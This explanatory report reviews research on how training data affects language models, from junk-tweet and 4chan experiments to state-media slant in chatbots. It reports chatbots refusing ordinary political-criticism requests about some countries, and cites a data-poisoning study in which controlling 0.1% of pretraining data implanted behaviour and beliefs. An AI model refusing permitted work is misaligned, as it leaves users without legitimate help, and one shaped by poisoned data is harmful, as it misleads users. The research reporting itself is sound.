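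Researchers tested the idea with invented sources. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers that used the aliases, along with statements about whom each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always matched the questions and answers, and those with the other never did. For example, a statement with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, "abc" lived in the UK.

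Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new people better when their statements had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned more from the source with the better record, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for doing so.

The difference was small. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and increased with size. In a variation where 95% of statements with the good tag were true and 95% of those with the bad tag were false, the model absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one. If training on real text works the same way, a respected newspaper's occasional errors will influence a model more than a disreputable site's occasional scoops.

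In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect in an easier task. They trained GPT-3 further on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also contained an unattributed description that matched one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

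| How often the unattributed descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model then gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model only had to repeat a description from one of two clearly labelled outlets. Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which it had to behave as the more reliable outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive. Both experiments tested what a model learns in training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) put the competing sources in the prompt instead and found that no model consistently favoured the more reliable one.

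In both experiments, a source counted as "reliable" if it agreed with the rest of the training text, which is a good guide to truth only if most of that text is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. In a data void, there may be too little other text to show that a source is wrong.

### Training with web addresses attached

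Those experiments marked every statement with its source, but the text that developers feed to a model often has no such label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled each document by putting the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it. They did this for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. The loss counted only the document's own tokens, so the model learned to predict a text given its address, but not to predict the address itself.

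A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained in this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Its answers also changed with the web address that Gao and colleagues put before a question. On a test of common-sense knowledge, it answered 60.9% of questions correctly with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, 53.6% with that of 4chan, and 54.7% with no address.

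The model had learned what kind of text goes with each address without being told which sites were good, and this was enough for it to give better answers when given one address than when given another. Scrambled addresses also worked as labels. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

*AI is (not) the new* attributes the loss of a claim's origin to how the technology works. These results suggest that the model can keep more of that information if developers include it in training, although a reader would still see only the answer. Labels don't settle which of two contradictory claims is true. A model trained with them learns to imitate both reliable and unreliable sites, and someone still has to choose which address to give it. The evidence on truthfulness is thin. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but Gao and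 colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

### Signals of truth inside the model

Researchers have also looked for a distinction between true and false statements in the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. A simple classifier using these numbers could separate true statements about which language a person speaks from altered ones with over 95% accuracy.

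They propose that such a signal develops because false statements tend to occur together. If a page has just said that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be false. A model that keeps track of this can predict the page better. To test the idea, Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial training texts that each contained two facts. With probability ρ both facts were correct, and otherwise random ones replaced both. When there are many possible wrong answers, a model that works out from the first fact which kind of text it has can save this many bits in predicting the second:

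H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is a full bit if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a small model to develop a signal separating true from false texts. The model, trained on texts that were 99% true, memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of examples, and the signal appeared after about 7,500.

It is less certain whether false statements cluster like this in real journalism. Ravfogel and colleagues studied 2,913 news articles with labels for each event, and found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But a "false" label marks an event that the article itself presents as not having happened, such as a strike that the union called off, so this is only indirect evidence that false reporting clusters.

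The signal affects what a model writes. After two false sentences, Llama 3 gave the correct ending of a third sentence a probability four to five times lower than after true ones. When the researchers pushed the signal towards "true", that probability rose. So a model can have learned the right answer and still produce a wrong one because the surrounding text looks unreliable. A question full of false claims might have the same effect on a chatbot, though these tests used only short factual statements.

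Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth signal as tracking consistency with most of the training data, so a misconception that most documents share would probably register as true.

A model might also go by whether a claim sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this on versions of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus, saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each version examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to judge less obvious ones. Some sounded false but were true (silver conducts electricity better than copper), and others were common misconceptions (frogs are reptiles).

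Performance didn't improve steadily with more training. Models learned to tell true claims from plausible ones, lost the ability and later regained it, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. The sharpest swing came in a related arithmetic test whose examples suggested a tempting but wrong pattern. A model with 32 billion parameters fell from 81% accuracy to zero and recovered within 40 billion tokens of training. Larger models resisted such patterns more often, but they still had sudden failures. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which kind the model uses.

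All of these versions predate post-training, which may even out some of the swings in a finished chatbot. But some differences survived it. After identical further training in mathematics, a version of Olmo 3 saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on a difficult science test, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Wen and colleagues did not repeat the test of true and plausible claims after post-training.

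## Experiments that train models on junk posts and false claims

Wen and colleagues followed models through ordinary pretraining, where good and bad text are mixed. Researchers can isolate the effect of the bad text by training copies of one model on different amounts of it and comparing the results. They have done this with viral tweets and toxic forum posts, but hardly at all with journalism.

### The "brain rot" experiment

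"Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental decline that trivial online content supposedly causes in people. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models.

The researchers started with four small open models that had already gone through pretraining and post-training: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). They gave one copy of each model extra pretraining on about 1.2 million tokens of junk posts from Twitter, now X, and another copy extra pretraining on the same amount of control posts. They then briefly post-trained both copies on 5,000 example instructions.

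The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition, based on engagement, counted posts as junk if they had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and 500 or fewer of these reactions. For the second definition, based on content, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or shallow lifestyle material, and as high quality if they were accurate, well sourced or thoughtful. Its labels matched those of three human raters 76% of the time.

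The largest effects appeared in Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition. The first column of scores comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model was told to think through step by step. The other two come from RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Training text | Science questions | Long-text tasks (average of 13) | Picking out common words in a long text |
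|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | 77.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract highlights the drops on science questions and the common-words task, though it gives slightly higher starting scores (74.9 and 84.4). The common-words score drops much more steeply than the long-text average. Another table gives that average as 86.1 rather than 80.0 for the half-junk mixture, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

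When junk was defined by content, training did clear damage only when all the posts were junk. The science score was 76.6 with no junk, 77.6 with 80% junk and 67.7 with 100% junk.

The other models lost less on the science questions. This table compares all four under the engagement definition.

| Model | Science, control posts | Science, junk posts | Long text, control posts | Long text, junk posts |
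|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

The average loss on science questions was 7.5 points, half the Llama figure. Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four models, lost almost nothing on long texts.

Xing and colleagues also report that training on junk posts made models more willing to follow harmful instructions and raised their scores for "dark traits" on a multiple-choice personality test. These results are much less consistent. Llama 3's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts and to 75.7 after training on junk, so the control posts alone produced more than half of the rise. Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed at or below 3 on every training mixture.

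### How much of the damage comes from junk

Extra training on almost any text can harm a finished model by partly overwriting what it learned in post-training. To check for this, Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on the same amount of text from C4, the filtered web corpus that The Washington Post examined, and in a separate run on the same amount of randomly chosen tweets.

| Extra pretraining text | Science questions | Long-text tasks |
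|---|---|---|
| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Filtered web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on clean web text lowered the model's score on the science questions by 10.6 points, about half the drop caused by junk. Random tweets lowered that score no more than clean web text did, but they hurt performance on long texts far more, probably because most tweets are so short. In the collection, 51% of the posts had 30 tokens or fewer, and only 1.3% had more than 100.

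The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model's weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap between junk and control on the long-text tasks shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. But the model also learned less from the posts at that rate, so a developer can't expect to avoid the damage and keep the new knowledge just by lowering it.

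Xing and colleagues tested one larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, whose score on the science questions without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They take this as a sign that size alone doesn't protect a model. But they trained no control copy of it, and the 8-billion-parameter model had lost 2.3 points on the same test after training on clean web text. Some of the larger model's loss may therefore come from further training itself rather than from the junk posts.

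### Skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama 3's wrong answers to the science questions by type of error. Most showed what they call "thought-skipping," in which the model gave an answer with no reasoning, reasoned without a plan, or announced a plan and left out some of the steps. After training on short, popular posts, the model got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 75% of those. A copy trained on posts selected only for being short got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of them.

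Training on junk posts lowered the model's score by 14.9 points when it was supposed to reason step by step, but by only 4.6 points when it answered the same questions without reasoning. This pattern suggests that the model lost more of its habit of working through a problem than of its knowledge. The sorting can't show how many false beliefs the model picked up, though, because an answer with no reasoning has no steps in which a factual error could appear.

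Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers made the errors more frequent. With criticism from GPT-4o-mini instead, the model skipped steps about as rarely after six rounds as it had before the junk training. But GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, was also supplying some of the logic and facts, so this wasn't quite a recovery.

Retraining helped somewhat. The most effective method was more post-training on up to 50,000 example instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Even then, the model remained 17.3 points below its original score on science questions, having regained only about 3 of the 20 points it lost. On long texts it remained 9 points below, having regained 14 of 23. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped less.

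The paper describes the damage as persistent, which is fair for repairs of this size, but developers normally use far more text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is more than two million times the size of the largest C4 repair. No one has tested whether a full round of commercial post-training would undo the damage.

### Popular posts and short posts

The engagement definition combines popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues also tested each separately. On science questions, the junk copy scored 16.6 points lower than the control when they divided posts only by popularity (over 500 reactions against none), and 10 points lower when they divided them only by length. Popularity made the bigger difference only for reasoning, although the abstract calls it the better indicator of harm. Length made a bigger difference on long texts (16.9 points against 13.7) and in how far the model went along with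 harmful requests (28.6 points against 6.4).

The effect of popularity is odd because popularity had almost no correlation with content quality in this collection. Repetition doesn't explain the effect either, since the short, popular posts had as varied a vocabulary as the control posts did and fewer exact duplicates (5.1% against 14.1%). They were angrier and more negative, and used "I" and "me" more often. Xing and colleagues suggest these features as possible causes but did not test them separately.

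If the finding holds up, it is a problem for developers who treat popularity as a sign of quality. OpenWebText, for example, included pages because Reddit users had upvoted links to them. But an upvoted link may lead to a long, careful article, and the tweet experiment did not test the effect of training on such articles.

### From viral tweets to journalism

The paper's abstract describes data quality as "a causal driver" of the decline, but the paper also calls the work a "pilot study", and the heading for its main result describes junk and decline as "associated". The causal claim is reasonable within the experiment, because the copies of each model differed only in the posts they received, and those that received junk mostly did worse. It is much less certain how far the result extends to other models and other kinds of text. A search found no independent replications.

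The experiments also used unrealistic amounts of junk. Llama 3 was barely affected when junk made up 20% of its extra training data, the lowest nonzero share tested. Posts with more than 500 reactions make up only 2.8% of the collection the researchers drew on. They calculate that social media and other user-written text makes up about 17% of the Pile, an older open corpus, but much of that is longer discussions. They acknowledge that they chose their mixtures as experimental doses, not as estimates of what any developer uses.

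The junk in this experiment also came last, with nothing to dilute it, whereas pretraining from scratch mixes a viral post with trillions of other tokens. The experiment therefore resembles updating a finished model with a batch of new social media posts more than building a new model.

The training text included no news articles or editorials, and the researchers didn't test the models on contested topics. A model that skips steps in a science problem may well also give a shallow answer about rent control, but these experiments don't show that. The little opinion writing in the collection may have counted as good text. Under the content definition, the high-quality group included so much long political commentary that it was more negative in tone than the junk group. The junk group mixed conspiracy theories with clickbait and holiday boasting, and Xing and colleagues say they cannot separate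 the effect of misinformation from the rest.

### Small amounts of planted text

A false claim can do harm if a model repeats it when asked about the subject, even if the claim doesn't make the model worse at science. Much less text can be enough to cause this. Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and others in which an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could implant unwanted behaviour in a model, including changes to the beliefs it expressed.

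In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that share would come to 5.9 billion tokens, about two and a half times what Wikipedia contributes. Few propaganda operations could get that much text past deduplication and quality filters, but a campaign about an obscure subject might not need that much. In Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent falsehood prevailed over the truth when it appeared more often on the same problems. If a subject has only a few hundred accurate pages, a few thousand false ones would outnumber them and still be a negligible part of the corpus.

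The overall share of bad text in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A model could learn the right facts about vaccines from a corpus with many false claims about celebrities. It could also learn false claims about a small war from a corpus that is 99.9% reliable, if the text about that war is wrong.

### The case for keeping some bad text

Removing bad text also has drawbacks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes models trained on corpora with different amounts of toxic text, meaning insults, threats and slurs. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the fewest toxic passages but were the worst at recognising toxic passages written by others. In the same experiments, filtering for general quality had no such drawback and improved performance even when it removed more than 10% of the data.

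In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also studied what happens after developers try to correct the model. They trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on a fixed set of about 20 billion tokens from C4, plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

The models trained with 4chan posts were more toxic at first. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, responses to one set of prompts averaged 49.5 for models trained with 10% 4chan posts and 41.4 for models trained with none. After the researchers applied a correction, the models trained with 4chan posts were less toxic than those trained without them.

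| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. The researchers look for a direction in those numbers that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then shift the numbers away from the toxic side. Weak steering barely affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering reduced that ability in both models, especially the one trained on 4chan data, so the 2.6 in the last row came with worse prediction of ordinary text.

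The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is geometric. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must share. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, as a vector of length 1, they measure how entangled the concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

The overlap is 0 when a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text will store toxicity mixed up with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it will disturb them too. Training on more toxic text could then help the model keep toxicity separate from those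 concepts.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained only on clean text. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models, and they don't recommend anything close to 25%.

The researchers tested only toxicity, and it is doubtful how far their result would apply to false claims. An insult is usually recognisable from its words, but a model can identify a wrong death toll only by comparing it with other text. Ravfogel and colleagues' work on truth signals offers some support for a parallel with toxicity. Tracking truth doesn't help a model if all of its training texts are true, so it may need some exposure to unreliable text to develop the signal. Neither group has shown that training a model on more falsehoods makes it easier to correct about them.

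Mediocre opinion writing is even harder to classify. It may choose evidence one-sidedly without containing any insults or false statements, and it isn't clear that a single direction corresponds to that kind of bias.

### The missing experiment on editorials and weak journalism

A search found no experiment that varied the share of opinion columns in the training text, or replaced careful reporting with careless reporting, and then measured the quality of the model's answers on contested topics. Such an experiment would answer the question directly. Gururangan and colleagues ran thousands of opinion pieces through a quality filter but trained no models on them, and work that gives models extra pretraining on state-scripted news measures slant rather than the quality of answers.

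The closest experiment comes from Norway, where publishers wanted payment for the use of their work and the government asked the National Library for evidence of its value. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on corpora with and without publishers' books and newspapers. They then further trained nine copies of the model that was trained without this material, each on a different selection of texts. One copy received only newspapers, 46.8 million documents with about 9 billion words. The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, including a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA.

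De la Rosa and colleagues found that books and newspapers tended to improve the performance of models trained on Norwegian text, while fiction seemed to lower it. Fan and colleagues, however, found that removing news publishers from English training data left average scores almost unchanged. Language may explain the difference, since newspapers probably make up a much larger share of the good text available in Norwegian than in English. But de la Rosa and colleagues treated newspapers as one block, which would have included editorials, columns and letters as well as reporting, so their experiment can't show which of these helped.

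The tools for a better experiment already exist. Wettig and colleagues used very small trial models to choose a mixture of topics and formats, much as the Olmo 3 developers did. The chosen mixture raised the average test score of a model with 1 billion parameters by 3 points, slightly more than the FineWeb-Edu filter achieved alone. Researchers could use the same procedure to vary the balance of reporting and opinion, but they would first have to divide the news category, because format labels don't distinguish a good investigation from a hasty rewrite.

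The choice of test would matter just as much. Wettig and colleagues found that one common test favoured text on science, history and health, as well as academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Another favoured tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion. Neither test includes the kind of question on which an editorial is likely to mislead, so a model trained on a mixture that scores very well on both could still give one-sided answers about immigration.

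Computing requirements are an obstacle only for the larger models. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 processors, which a university could afford. But models of that size write poor arguments whatever they are trained on, so researchers would learn little from testing their balance or depth of reasoning. The Norwegian models were seven times as large, and training one from scratch took about 50,000 processor-hours. Extra training of an existing model took between 5,000 and 9,000 processor-hours, so that design is more practical, provided that the researchers include a control copy trained on neutral text.

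Researchers would also need to match the columns and news reports closely, because differences in subject, length and vocabulary could by themselves change a model's scores. A fair comparison would pair columns with reports about the same events and use the same number of tokens from each. It would also score accuracy, sourcing, balance and depth of reasoning separately, because training on opinion writing could improve some and worsen others. For example, a columnist may be careless with a figure but explain at length why it matters, which a 200-word agency report has little room to do.

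## Whether slanted media in the training data shifts political answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues published *State media control influences large language models* in *Nature* in May 2026. Its six studies together test whether a government's control of its own press changes how American chatbots describe that government. One of the six is an experiment on news articles that the Chinese government scripted, and nobody has run the same experiment on editorials.

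The studies measure slant, a consistent tendency to favour one side, which is different from inaccuracy or poor reasoning. An answer that describes China's railways and its fall in poverty but leaves out its jailed journalists may be slanted even if every sentence is true, and a balanced answer can contain mistakes. In most of the tests, a judge read two answers and chose the one that reflected more positively on China. The judges didn't check facts or arguments, so a falsehood, a selective list of facts and a gentler tone could all produce the same result.

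### Scripted news in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated text. One has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for this text in the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl's archive.

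They compared documents by the five-word sequences they shared, and counted a match when the similarity reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants read pairs that scored only 0.2 to 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source. Most matching pages reuse some passages rather than reprint a whole article.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about that rate. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the name.

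*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for the political science website Good Authority, describes such text as 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares passages matching the state's text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio was about 12.

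Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still miss nearly nine in ten matches. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think the matches appear on other sites mainly because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. If so, many of the 3.1 million documents are ordinary pages that repeat official phrases, and the figure overstates how many propaganda articles the corpus contains. But the count may also miss some propaganda, because the two collections cover only part of what the state writes or orders.

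Finding this text in an open corpus doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it, and either company could have filtered it out. To check, the researchers chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorised if the model's ending closely resembled the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

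In a sample of the corpus, 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one observed ending, compared with 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases weren't simply easier to guess. This wording was therefore very probably in the models' training data. The test doesn't measure how much of it was there, or whether it affected the models' answers to political questions.

### Training a model on scripted news

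The researchers couldn't retrain a commercial model, so they continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training text included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on articles the government had scripted and a second on other articles from state-controlled Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web pages, excluding those that resembled state-coordinated text.

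All the copies then went through the same brief post-training, almost entirely in English, and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy of Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. If the extra text made no difference, the new answer would be more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time.

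The other two copies were controls, one trained on general Chinese web pages and the other on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers. Both also gave more favourable answers, though less so than the copy trained on scripted articles. Part of the 80% is therefore an effect of Chinese text in general, and only the difference between the copies can be attributed to the scripts.

The percentage also doesn't measure how large the changes were, because a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately, scripted news still had the largest effect. After ten times as much training, the answers to one question show how far a model could shift.

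| Extra pretraining text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, because power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country with a "people's democracy" |

Another example shows why slant and error need separate tests. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy trained on scripted news praised them without reservation. The copy trained on unscripted state news called them fair but mentioned government influence and rules that limit who can stand. The plainest factual error came from the copy trained on general web pages, which described the elections as part of a multi-party system. China has other legal parties, but none may compete with the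 Communist Party for power.

This is the best causal evidence in the six studies, because the copies differed only in the text they received. However, as in the experiment with junk tweets, the new text came last in training, when it has the most influence. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, and present the result as a plausible mechanism.

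The scripted news had a smaller effect when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, even though the examples were general instructions with no political purpose. A commercial model with a lot of Chinese post-training might therefore be less affected by such news than Llama 2 was. The main result also held in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model.

The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some characters, and so some tokens, with Chinese. Answers in English changed less. This difference between languages gave the researchers a way to look for the same effect in models whose training data they couldn't see.

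### The same question in Chinese and English

If state-coordinated text influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers first tested this on GPT-3.5 with 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

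A larger test used language models as judges. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for its GPT-4o. Several of the models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which would fit those governments' friendly coverage in Chinese media. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern.

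Researchers' questions can be unnaturally blunt ("Is Xi Jinping a dictator?"), so the fifth study used 952 questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers to these questions, which all mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, again showed the gap between languages. In a sample of Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics, people asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, more often than they asked it for information, so some of the slant may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

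A gap between languages has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do, even without scripted news. English-language text about China has its own slant, so the test can't show which answer is closer to the truth. A model could also give friendlier answers either because it was trained on a lot of official praise or because censorship kept critical articles from appearing online. Waight and colleagues count both as effects of state control, but removing all the scripted text from the training data would fix only the first.

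### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looks for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. They asked about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its national language favoured its government.

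They also checked whether models simply give more positive answers in some languages. When they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. Using Spanish instead of English as the comparison language didn't change the result, and using Chinese changed it only for Claude 3 Sonnet.

These checks make the explanation more credible, but the study still only shows a correlation across countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages and how much care developers take with those languages in post-training. The researchers accept that each of their studies could have another explanation, but argue that media control explains all six results better than any alternative. They seem to be right that there is an effect, but none of the studies can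 show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media.

Post-training can also carry a government's restrictions into a chatbot. In the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The board sent identical requests for political criticism from Australia to ten models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries.

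Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all those about Donald Trump and King Charles. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals. Propaganda in the training data is unlikely to explain a refusal that cites a foreign law. Developers' training on what to refuse is a more plausible explanation, although the board's test didn't examine causes.

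### Results from newer models

The original tests used models that their makers have since retired. When the paper came out, the researchers repeated several of the studies on then-current models. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The relationship with press freedom also reappeared, and Good Authority calls the pattern "unmistakable" in GPT-5.5.

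The new tests differ from the old ones, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has grown. A panel of six models did most of the judging, and the researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language. In the original tests, a refusal went to the judge and usually lost. Leaving out refusals matters most for models that refuse often, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 23.8% of the questions in the comparison of Chinese and English. In the test across countries, *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining answers may not be typical.

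DeepSeek V4 Pro also reveals a limit of comparing languages. Its Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, which makes it look less slanted than other models. In fact its English answers about China were already very favourable. To measure this, the researchers compared models with each other as well as across languages, and gave each combination of model and language a score s. In *Cross-Model Audit*, the scores come from a standard method for ranking competitors, the Bradley-Terry model:

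P(i is judged more favourable than j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A comparison of languages measures only the gap between a model's Chinese and English scores, so a model that scores 0 and 1 looks as slanted as one that scores 3 and 4. On the common scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds about 40 times those of the average model.

### When slanted media are likely to matter

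Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. The role of consistency fits Krestnikov's finding that a consistent error competes with the truth far better than scattered errors do. The influence can also be benign, since a small additional study by Waight and colleagues, on vaccine schedules, found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way.

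Most opinion journalism in English meets none of these conditions well, because English text is plentiful and comes from many countries, and columnists disagree with each other. A talking point that hundreds of sites repeat in nearly the same words would come closer to meeting them. So would a newspaper group that dominates a small language, whether or not a government owns it.

The researchers have no evidence that governments intended the text in these studies to influence chatbots, whereas Russia's Pravda network seems to target chatbots deliberately. Even without such intent, state media have an advantage because they are usually free to read, while many of the better newspapers in democracies charge readers and block crawlers.

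### Left- and right-leaning text

Slant in English-language training data is easier to study in open corpora. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took large random samples from the datasets behind three open models. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with non-political documents counted as neutral.

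| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 11B, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
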